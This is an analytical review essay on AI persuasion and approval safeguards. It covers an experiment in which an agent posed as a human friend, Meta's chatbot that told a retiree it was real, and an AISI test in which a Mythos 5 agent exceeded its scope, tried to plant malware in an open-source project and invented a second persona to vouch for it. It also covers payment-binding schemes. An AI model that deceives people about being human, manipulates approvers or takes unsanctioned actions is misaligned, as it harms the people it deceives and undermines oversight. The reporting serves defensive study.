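The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger than the evidence for a difference in compliance. If there were no real difference in trust, a gap this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.007). The compliance rates correspond to about 10 of 22 people for the agent and 4 for the human. Since everyone received both requests, the usual test counts only people who agreed to one and refused the other. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, six people agreed only to the agent's request and none only to the human's, a significant difference (p = 0.03).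 If one of the four refused the agent, the split is 7 to 1, which is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

The two partners also made different requests. The human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona claimed to have helped improve. This made the agent's request a favour to a new friend, who had first mentioned the work two days earlier. The researchers told Greenberg that participants might have become suspicious if both partners had asked for the same thing. Swapping the two apps for half of the participants would have avoided this problem and shown how much of the gap came from the app and its story.

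Greenberg writes that the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but their paper doesn't support this. The human partners were recruited from the university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and more desperate motives. In the experiment, the agent did better than trained beginners, but whether it would do better than a professional is unknown.

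Agreeing to install the app wasn't necessarily a mistake, either. The app was safe and available in the official app stores, so a participant who checked it would have found nothing wrong. The partners had also introduced themselves as members of the study team, which gave participants a reason for trust that scam victims don't have. The compliance rates measure how willing people were to do a small favour, and the researchers don't use them to predict how many would hand over their savings.

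### Attention and emotional trust

The agent's advantage was clearest in the sense of connection and in emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in a partner. Its lead in trust that a partner would keep promises was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Research on warm chatbots likewise provides clearer evidence of an effect on disclosure than on trust.

Participants called the agent a good listener, and one described its company as "almost addictive". They sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. Better conversation may explain some of that, but an agent can also reply at any hour, and this one's software restarted the chat after long silences. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's message quality from the effect of the attention it gave. A scammer wouldn't need to separate them, because an agent can provide both to many victims at once.

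### Why so few people noticed

Only one participant concluded during the week that a partner was an AI. Others had doubts but accepted the agent's denials and excuses, even when it forgot their name. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had overlooked as obvious clues.

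A change in the odds could produce the same pattern without any bias. Suppose the oddities in a partner's messages are ten times as likely to come from an AI as from a person. Someone who assumes that one online contact in 1,000 is an AI would put the chance that this partner is one at about 1 percent, and would be right to carry on as before. Once they know that one of two partners is an AI, the same clues raise the chance to 10 in 11, or 91 percent, which happens to match the participants' success rate. If this is what happened, telling people that an AI might be present would help them more than teaching them to spot one.

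Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. No model admitted it in 300 attempts. They later repeated the test with newer models. Greenberg reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still never admitted to being an AI, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did so when told that using AI to deceive people was unethical. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did.

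Anthropic told Greenberg that the study didn't reflect its current safeguards, since the Claude model in the week-long experiment dates from early 2025 and is no longer available. The company has since added fraud detection and tests each new model on simulated romance scams. Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 percent of those conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, whereas their agent only befriended people. Both claims can be true, since a model may refuse to promote a fake investment but still, when told to, pass as a human friend until a human scammer takes over.

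Software that screens messages has the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations from the trust-building stage. None of the tools correctly flagged any of the conversations, because each message was friendly and contained nothing to flag. One tool, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 2 percent of them, but for innocent remarks. It flagged 97.6 percent of tax scams in a comparison set.

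The researchers suggest software that monitors a whole conversation for warning signs, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. They also suggest that users test a suspicious chat partner with tasks that people do better than language models, such as certain counting puzzles. These puzzles may stop working as models improve, and they don't help against a scam in which a human takes over at the end.

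### A chatbot that claimed to be real

A company's own chatbot can mislead people about what it is without any scammer involved. Reuters' *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been in a diminished state since a stroke. He became infatuated with "Big sis Billie", a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a young woman. Meta had developed an earlier version of the character with Kendall Jenner. In March 2025, Wongbandue packed to visit a friend in New York. His wife was alarmed and told him he no longer knew anyone there.

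The "friend" was the chatbot. The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, says the chatbot had repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and given him an address. He fell near a car park while hurrying in the dark to catch a train, and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

The fall was an accident, and nothing suggests that Meta wanted anyone to travel to meet the persona. Nobody can know whether the man would have stayed at home if the chatbot had told him the truth. But the invitation was false, because there was nobody to meet. A persona that flirts, claims to be human and suggests a meeting is likely to mislead some users, and those with impaired judgement are the least able to recognise that it is not a person.

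Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain to Reuters why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said that the character wasn't Jenner and didn't claim to be her. That statement doesn't settle whether the chatbot claimed to be a person. Reuters also obtained internal Meta guidelines that had allowed chatbots to make things up and to engage in "sensual" banter with children. Meta confirmed that the document existed.

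Reuters later won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on Meta's chatbots and fraudulent advertisements. OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, credits the investigation with prompting regulatory and corporate responses. Protections limited to minors would not have covered Wongbandue. A ban on chatbots claiming to be human would have addressed his case more directly. Scammers would ignore such a ban, but a company can enforce it in its own product.

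### An agent that invented a supporter

People gave the scam agent and Big sis Billie their human personas. In July 2026, however, an agent invented false identities without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve security challenges on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.

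AISI ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). These runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that it had mistakenly linked to its task. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The maintainer is much like a user facing an approval prompt, except that the agent works for someone else. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press for approval.

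Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the proposed change while looking for projects for his portfolio. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, recounts how he posted a public warning that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison quotes a summary of the model's reasoning from AISI's technical report, in which the model planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second message so that it would look independent.

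SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt his own conclusion after both accounts contradicted him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

Press accounts tend to credit Demir, while AISI emphasises the maintainer who caught and refused the code. The accounts are compatible, since Demir warned publicly and the maintainer could reject the change. AISI also mentions that a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, a precaution that mattered because the agent briefly gained access to that environment during the test. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

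AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. It can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed models with safety training wouldn't need to be told.

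AISI's staff noticed the activity only when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. They then contained it within about an hour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

### What the targets could check

Demir and the maintainer could examine the code itself, which does the same thing whoever wrote it. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker and never realised that he was arguing with an AI, but the mistake did not affect his test. When people can check what they are asked to accept, they don't need to know who or what is asking.

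Participants in the week-long experiment could check the app, but they had little besides the messages to help them judge whether their new friend was real. The rules prohibited calls and photographs, and barred participants from discussing the study with anyone until it was over, so they couldn't get a second opinion. Real scammers similarly isolate their victims by moving them to private messaging apps. A video call wouldn't necessarily expose a scammer. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they routinely used face-swapping software for short calls.

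Wongbandue's wife raised a simple and relevant objection, but it didn't stop him. Outside information protects people only if they can weigh it against what they want to believe, which a stroke and an infatuation had made harder for him. Demir also wavered, but he had no attachment to the people contradicting him and knew how to settle the question.

Time may also have mattered. The scam agent had a week to build a relationship, and real scams often last months. AISI's timeline of the attempt on the open-source project covers only 34.5 hours. The agent was dealing with strangers who had no reason to trust it, so it invented a supporter. None of these cases tested the effect of time directly, but a patient agent might make several useful contributions to a project before asking for something harmful.

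The way open-source projects work also helped the maintainer. The code stays as it is until a maintainer accepts a change, so waiting does little harm and a maintainer who has doubts will naturally refuse. The discussion was public, which let an outsider raise the alarm. In a private chat, nobody else sees the request, and a person who hesitates risks offending a friend.

Even so, AISI judged the margin between failure and success to be narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being vigilant. One refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers would catch such a change, and an agent can try many projects. If each maintainer independently refused 95 percent of malicious changes, an agent that submitted 50 would still have a 92 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

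## AI persuaders compared with expert humans

The agent in the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues competed with human partners who had only six hours of training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with much stronger opponents, including world championship debaters and professional fundraisers. Across four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI models were more persuasive than the experts.

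Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants discussed one of ten policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, by text with a person or an AI model, and weren't told which. A conversation typically took 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group talked with an AI model about something non-political. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between a group's final ratings and the control group's, after adjusting for each person's starting view, the issue and how many conversations the person had already had.

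Some of the human persuaders were laypeople who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. Experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, practised on live participants, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, saw the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, gives these results for AI and professional canvassers, relative to the control group:

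| | AI | Canvassers | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points out of 100) | 12.8 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Share of the £1 bonus donated (percentage points) | 17.2 | 6.4 | 10.8 (6.4 to 15.1) |

By these figures, AI raised donations 2.7 times as much as the canvassers did. In the current version, from November, the ratio is more than three. Any such ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 12.8 points in the June version. The June estimate of the absolute difference is more precise, with AI raising about 11 pence more per person. More people gave after talking with AI, and those who gave donated more.

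In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, typically 4.5 to 10 months after their conversations. Changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a human or an AI had caused them, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This fading matters a great deal to a political campaign, but it does little to help someone who has been persuaded to approve a bank transfer, because the money leaves at once.

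### Speed and the volume of information

The AI models' main advantage in changing opinions seems to have been how much information they gave. They had instructions to persuade by providing information and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. To test whether this explained their lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 51 words that arrived after about 92 seconds. These models made only about 12 claims per conversation.

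The debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After coaching, they still lost to the unrestricted models but could tie with the slowed-down ones.

Instructions alone couldn't fix the length of the models' messages, because some models overshot the target and others undershot it. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

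target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' mean message length, M is the model's mean so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 words halfway through, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. The model's average message length therefore matches the debaters', but single messages could be longer or shorter.

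Slowing the models down had its largest effect on participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, which each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by a little over half as much. Participants also found the slower models more human-like.

Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI after adjusting for the number of claims. Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 12 claims to 36 adds roughly as much as going from 4 to 12.

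This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't prove that facts alone explain the difference. Shorter and slower messages also leave less room for examples and answers to objections. The chat software also limited the humans, who couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. Claims were counted whether or not they were true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

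### Getting people to act

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers suggests that information has less influence on what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments. AI models talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or facial recognition. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

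The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. In the first experiment, people also donated 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. Participants could earn more money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked about the petition clicked 2.3 more times on average. This difference depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty.

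The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

With so few data points, the experiments could have missed a real relationship. Even assuming each combination's effect is exact, the 95 percent intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. The eight strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, with effects between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation for opinions to predict.

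Neither experiment gave any sign that more information leads to more action. Opinions changed most in the conditions where people said they had learned most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but learning had no such link with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, the instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at winning signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, so an informative conversation can lead to action.

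Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who had. People may need facts to be convinced that a cause is good, but supporters may mainly need someone to ask them to sign.

### What explains the donations

Both papers report that a short conversation with AI can change what people do, and that information is associated with changes of opinion. The donation experiment took its strategy from the petition study. The model had to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because facts of this kind had won more signatures than facts about the issue.

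But the explanation for AI's lead over the debaters may not apply to its lead over the canvassers in raising money. If the volume of information doesn't drive action, something else may have led people to donate more. The researchers didn't repeat the donation experiment with a slowed-down model, which would have helped settle this.

Participants' ratings are of limited help. They rated AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, such as stirring emotion or helping them plan when to act, although the model had instructions to use only one. AI may have done all seven better, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated the AI highly on everything.

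The effect on giving also varies widely, from 4.9 points of the bonus in the petition study to 17.2 in the June version of the comparison with canvassers. The experiments used different models, charities and instructions, so neither figure is a general measure of how much AI can get people to give.

### From a petition to an approval prompt

None of these experiments involved an agent asking its own user for permission. Participants had agreed to a paid conversation, the causes were mostly respectable, and saying yes meant giving only a signature or a few pence. A user facing a harmful request has more to lose, and the request may look suspicious.

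Both papers warn that it may be hard to get people to talk with an AI for this long outside a paid survey. This is less of a problem for an agent, because its user is already reading its messages and wants its help. The user also wants the task finished, much like the petition supporters who hadn't yet signed, and approving takes less effort than filling in a form on another website. In these respects, the experiments might understate an agent's influence.

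An agent has little time to persuade someone within an approval prompt. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short description took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide, which is far too little to absorb dozens of claims. If the volume of information matters for approvals, most of the persuasion would have to happen in the conversation before the prompt appears.

More information can also make people refuse, as the fuller prompts in the same experiment did with unsafe requests. But the facts in those prompts came from software that recorded the agent's actions, while the AI persuaders in the opinion experiments chose their own facts. Even explanations that favour a recommendation can have mixed effects. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), engineers accepted or rejected code changes with three levels of explanation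 from an AI. The fullest explanations produced the most trust, but engineers followed the AI's recommendation most often when the explanations were moderate.

Persuasion is mainly a danger to people who read approval prompts, since those who click through them approve harmful actions anyway. In the experiment by Yan, people who had to approve each action stopped 59.6 percent of unwanted actions. If persuasion raised their approvals by 19.7 points, as it raised signatures in the second petition experiment, they would stop 39.9 percent, and about 50 percent more unwanted actions would get through. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Even if persuasion eliminated every refusal, the number that got through would rise by only 16 percent.

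### Assistants that influence their own users

In the opinion experiments, participants talked with a stranger. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested shopping assistants that steered the people they were helping. Each of the 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive after the study, and the researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books for promotion.

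| How people shopped | Chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked promoted books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chat format made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade. Telling people about the promotion didn't help much, and the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could be due to chance. Only 14.6 percent of people reported noticing any bias in the chatbot that hid its aim, compared with 22.3 percent for the one that persuaded without hiding it.

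Many of these choices may have done the buyer no harm. People could swap their book for a dollar, and most of those who had kept it still chose to keep it after learning which books the chatbot was promoting. Other experiments have included worse options but less realistic decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a randomised trial with 233 people, found that agents with hidden incentives shifted participants' preferences toward harmful options, but it measured those preferences through ratings. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used hypothetical money in its investment task.

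An agent's past work may add to its influence, and ideally a bad record would reduce it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

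When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell when to stop following advice, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the always-right one. Following advice was reasonable, because a separate group of students had got only 47 percent of these two-option questions right on their own.

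Users who approve an agent's actions often lack feedback too. They may notice within days that they let the agent delete the wrong folder, but never learn that they let it send private data to an outsider. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues that did give feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts, so a colleague's warning might still outweigh an agent's assurance.

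### Passwords and fixed rules

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a request for credentials, but it studied only 84 people in China, most of them university students. They used chatbots for study, work and everyday tasks, and some of the chatbots secretly tried to obtain a particular kind of personal information. Chatbots that sought authenticating information, which proves who someone is, obtained some in 43.7 percent of conversations. Chatbots that sought personal information in general obtained no authenticating information.

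To protect participants' privacy, the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so some people may have made theirs up. The 43.7 percent figure also covers a whole category of information, so it isn't the rate at which people would give up a password. In one conversation that Zhang and colleagues describe, a participant refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it.

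That participant didn't have to judge whether the chatbot's reasons were good. A rule against giving passwords to a chatbot works no matter how persuasive the request is, and it rarely blocks anything useful. Approvals are harder to protect with such a rule, because a user who never approved a payment or a deletion would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

No published experiment seems to have measured how much an agent's arguments change what its own users approve. Yan varied the permission system, and Hossain and colleagues varied the facts in the prompt, but neither varied how hard the agent argued. A direct test would keep the proposed actions the same and change only what the agent wrote about them, from a bare description to a case built up over the whole conversation. It would need both harmless and harmful requests, to show whether persuasion makes people worse at telling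 them apart or just more willing to approve both.

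## Payment approval outside the conversation

An agent that writes its own approval prompts can describe one action and take another. Security researchers have shown that attackers can exploit such mismatches.

Joshi, whose friend received a payment link from the assistant Instinct, argues in his Hindustan Times column that people should give consent somewhere the agent can't control. For a bank transfer, that means the bank's app or a channel approved by a regulator, never a link in a chat. European payment rules that predate AI agents address part of this problem.

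### Tying an approval to an amount and a payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks and other payment providers to apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards. Payers must identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

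For remote payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering.

The regulation's preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows the code to be a digital signature as well as a number that the payer types in. A banking app could use a secret key on the phone to sign the amount, the payee and a transaction number together. A different amount would need a different signature, which an agent without the key couldn't produce.

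Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of headphones for €40. The agent fills the basket and starts the payment. The banking app displays €40 and the shop's name, the user approves with a fingerprint, and the app generates a code for that amount and that shop. If the agent then submits the payment as €400, the code doesn't match and the bank refuses it. The bank also refuses if the agent tries to send the €40 to another shop or reuse the code.

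The agent could instead request €400 from the start while telling the user in the chat that the price is €40. The banking app would then display €400, the true amount, which the agent couldn't alter. The user could still approve the payment without looking, but comparing two prices is much easier than judging a technical command.

Dynamic linking doesn't cover the item being bought. If the agent orders the wrong headphones for €40 from the same shop, the amount and the payee are both correct.

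Some payments go through without these checks. Article 16 lets providers exempt remote payments of up to €30 if earlier ones since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Read literally, this exemption alone would let an agent spend up to €130 or €180 before the user had to authenticate again, depending on which limit the provider uses. The €40 purchase exceeds the €30 limit, but Article 18 allows providers with low fraud rates to exempt larger payments that they assess as low-risk. Users can also put a shop on a list of trusted payees. Such exemptions limit approval fatigue, but each one removes a screen that the agent can't control.

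### Mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. It binds the user's approval to the contents of the order as well as the price and payee. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the design treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions from influencing an agent.

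AP2 records what the user has authorised in digitally signed documents called mandates. A purchase needs two of them.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | The order, signed by the shop | The payee, amount and payment method, and a reference to the order |
| Who checks it | The shop | The provider of the user's payment details, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

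Both mandates contain a hash of the order, a short string computed from its contents. Changing any item or price changes the hash, so an approval for one order doesn't work for another.

When the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the shop signs it. The agent then drafts the two mandates and passes them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that displays them, confirms the user's identity and signs them if the user agrees. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* doesn't allow a language model to do any of the trusted surface's work. The agent takes the signed mandates to the payment companies and the shop, which check them with ordinary software. If the agent switched the headphones after the user had approved them, the shop would find that the hash no longer matched.

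A bank or an independent digital wallet can run the trusted surface. The company that provides the agent can also run it, even inside the same app. In that case the company signs the mandates with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. This protects users from the agent's mistakes and from planted instructions. It offers much less protection against a company that wants to steer its users, because the company controls both the agent's arguments and the layout of the approval screen. Joshi's rule would put the approval in the bank's app.

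In a study by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots persuaded shoppers to choose promoted books. Even an independent approval screen wouldn't have helped these shoppers, because it would have shown the correct title and price, and they would have approved the purchase.

### Standing instructions

AP2 also covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to buy a jacket in a certain colour once its price falls below a threshold. Because the final order doesn't exist yet, the user approves an "open" mandate that sets limits on what the agent may buy.

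The agent first has to restate its interpretation of the user's request, and the user confirms this and authenticates. The limits can cover the shops, the acceptable items, the price, the total budget, the dates and how often the agent may buy. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check that the order is within the limits.

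These limits cap the damage, though the cap may be high. A user who allows one purchase of up to $100 a month for a year has authorised up to $1,200 of spending. A total budget of $1,000 would lower the cap to that amount. The cap also depends on careful bookkeeping. AP2 forbids the agent's software to sign overlapping orders under one instruction, but it doesn't require payment companies to reject them, only permits them to.

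Software can enforce a limit only if someone has expressed it in terms the software can check. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to check, but AP2 defines no limit that covers closeness to the stage. The shop could enforce that condition if the mandate listed the acceptable seats by item number. Otherwise the agent chooses the seats, and it could spend $990 on seats at the back without violating its mandate.

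Narrow instructions are safer, but they take longer to write and are more likely to rule out a purchase the user would have wanted. Users can instead ask to approve each order, as Yan's participants did with most of their rules, but then they have to be available. AP2 recommends that instructions expire as soon as the task allows, and that agents report their actions to users. A shop unsure whether an order fits the instructions can also require the user to come back and approve it.

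### OAuth consent screens

Agents commonly get access to email, calendars and files through OAuth, a standard that lets one app use an account with another service without learning the password. The app sends the user to the service's own page, which lists the access the app wants, such as reading and sending email. If the user agrees, the service gives the app a token, a digital key that the app presents with each request. Many services let the app renew its access without asking the user again.

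| | What the user approves | When the approval ends |
|---|---|---|
| Payment with dynamic linking | One amount to one payee | After one use |
| AP2, user present | One order, with its price and payee | After that order |
| AP2, standing instruction | Any purchase within set limits | When it expires or the limits are used up |
| OAuth consent | Any action of a certain kind | Often only when the user withdraws it |

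An OAuth consent page meets Joshi's demand that the agent not control where people consent. But the user agrees before the agent has proposed a particular action, so there is no action to check against what they wanted. An agent with permission to manage a mailbox can usually delete one message or thousands, and the email service can't determine which the user intended. If the agent asks before a large deletion, that prompt comes from the agent or the software around it, and its wording may again fail to match the action.

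OAuth approvals can be narrower. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an app request approval as specific as one payment to one payee, if the service supports it. This works well for payments because an amount, a payee and a list of goods describe most of what matters. An email is harder to summarise. In the example from Hossain and colleagues, the recipient and file name were both acceptable, but the contents of the attachment were harmful.

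### Competing payment schemes

In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, which replace passwords. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop the payment standards. Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google for keeping a shared record of what users have approved. AP2's specification is at version 0.2, which The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes as a pre-release number.

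Other schemes include Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol (The Paypers, *Mastercard joins Google on new protocol*). Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that in August 2026 Visa, Mastercard, the stablecoin company Rain and about two dozen other firms formed a group to standardise how agents get authorisation for payments. A month later, McConvey (2026) reported on efforts to make the rival schemes work together, in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. PYMNTS (2026) expects that no single protocol will win, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*.

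Shops and banks can support several protocols at once, but users may struggle if each agent and wallet shows a different approval screen, because they can't easily learn what a genuine one looks like. That would make it harder to resolve Joshi's complaint about legitimate products that resemble scams.

### Victims who approve the right payment

Binding ensures that the payment matches what the user approved, but the user may have been wrong to approve it. Bank fraud gives some idea of how often this happens. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money themselves, usually through their bank's genuine app or website. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 248,070 such cases in the UK in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, 19 percent more than the year before. The average loss was about £2,300.

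UK Finance, which represents the banks, divides these cases into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay someone legitimate but a criminal redirects the money, for example by sending new account details in a solicitor's name. In the second, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is dishonest, as in fake investments, romance scams and sales of goods that never arrive.

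Redirected payments cost victims £139.3 million in 2025, about 13 percent less than in 2024. Payments to dishonest payees cost £437.2 million, up 35 percent, and made up 76 percent of all losses. The increase may partly reflect older crimes, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what happened and report it.

Better approval screens help mainly with the first group. Banks can check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. UK Finance writes that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings. An agent that had persuaded its user to make a bad purchase would pose the same problem, since the screen would accurately show a payment the user wanted to make.

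Card fraud shows that approval steps still have some value, even though criminals can get around them. Criminals talk people into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect their cards, then use the codes to make a payment or to add the card to a digital wallet, which is especially useful to them because it allows more than one payment. UK Finance says that passcodes and similar measures have nevertheless reduced the average loss per case, which for remote purchases fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled over the same period, so total losses hardly changed.

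### Who bears the loss

Since October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The excess is £100 and the maximum reimbursement is £85,000 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The sending and receiving firms share the liability. Seers writes in a Reuters report that the UK is still the only country to require this reimbursement.

According to UK Finance, victims got back 88 percent of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. Seers reports that banks returned £354.3 million for 2025, or 61 percent of all authorised fraud losses that year. The percentages differ partly because the rules don't cover every case.

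It is less clear whether reimbursement also reduces fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation for the regulator, which found that the UK's policies had reduced losses in their first year. But UK Finance's figures show losses rising in 2025. Both could be right if losses would have risen even more without the policies, or if the two sources cover different payments and periods. UK Finance also has an interest in the argument, because it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost.

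Unlike an approval screen, reimbursement protects people who weren't paying attention. It also gives banks a financial reason to stop suspicious payments. But the UK rules address fraud, and a user whose agent overpays an honest shop hasn't necessarily been the victim of a crime.

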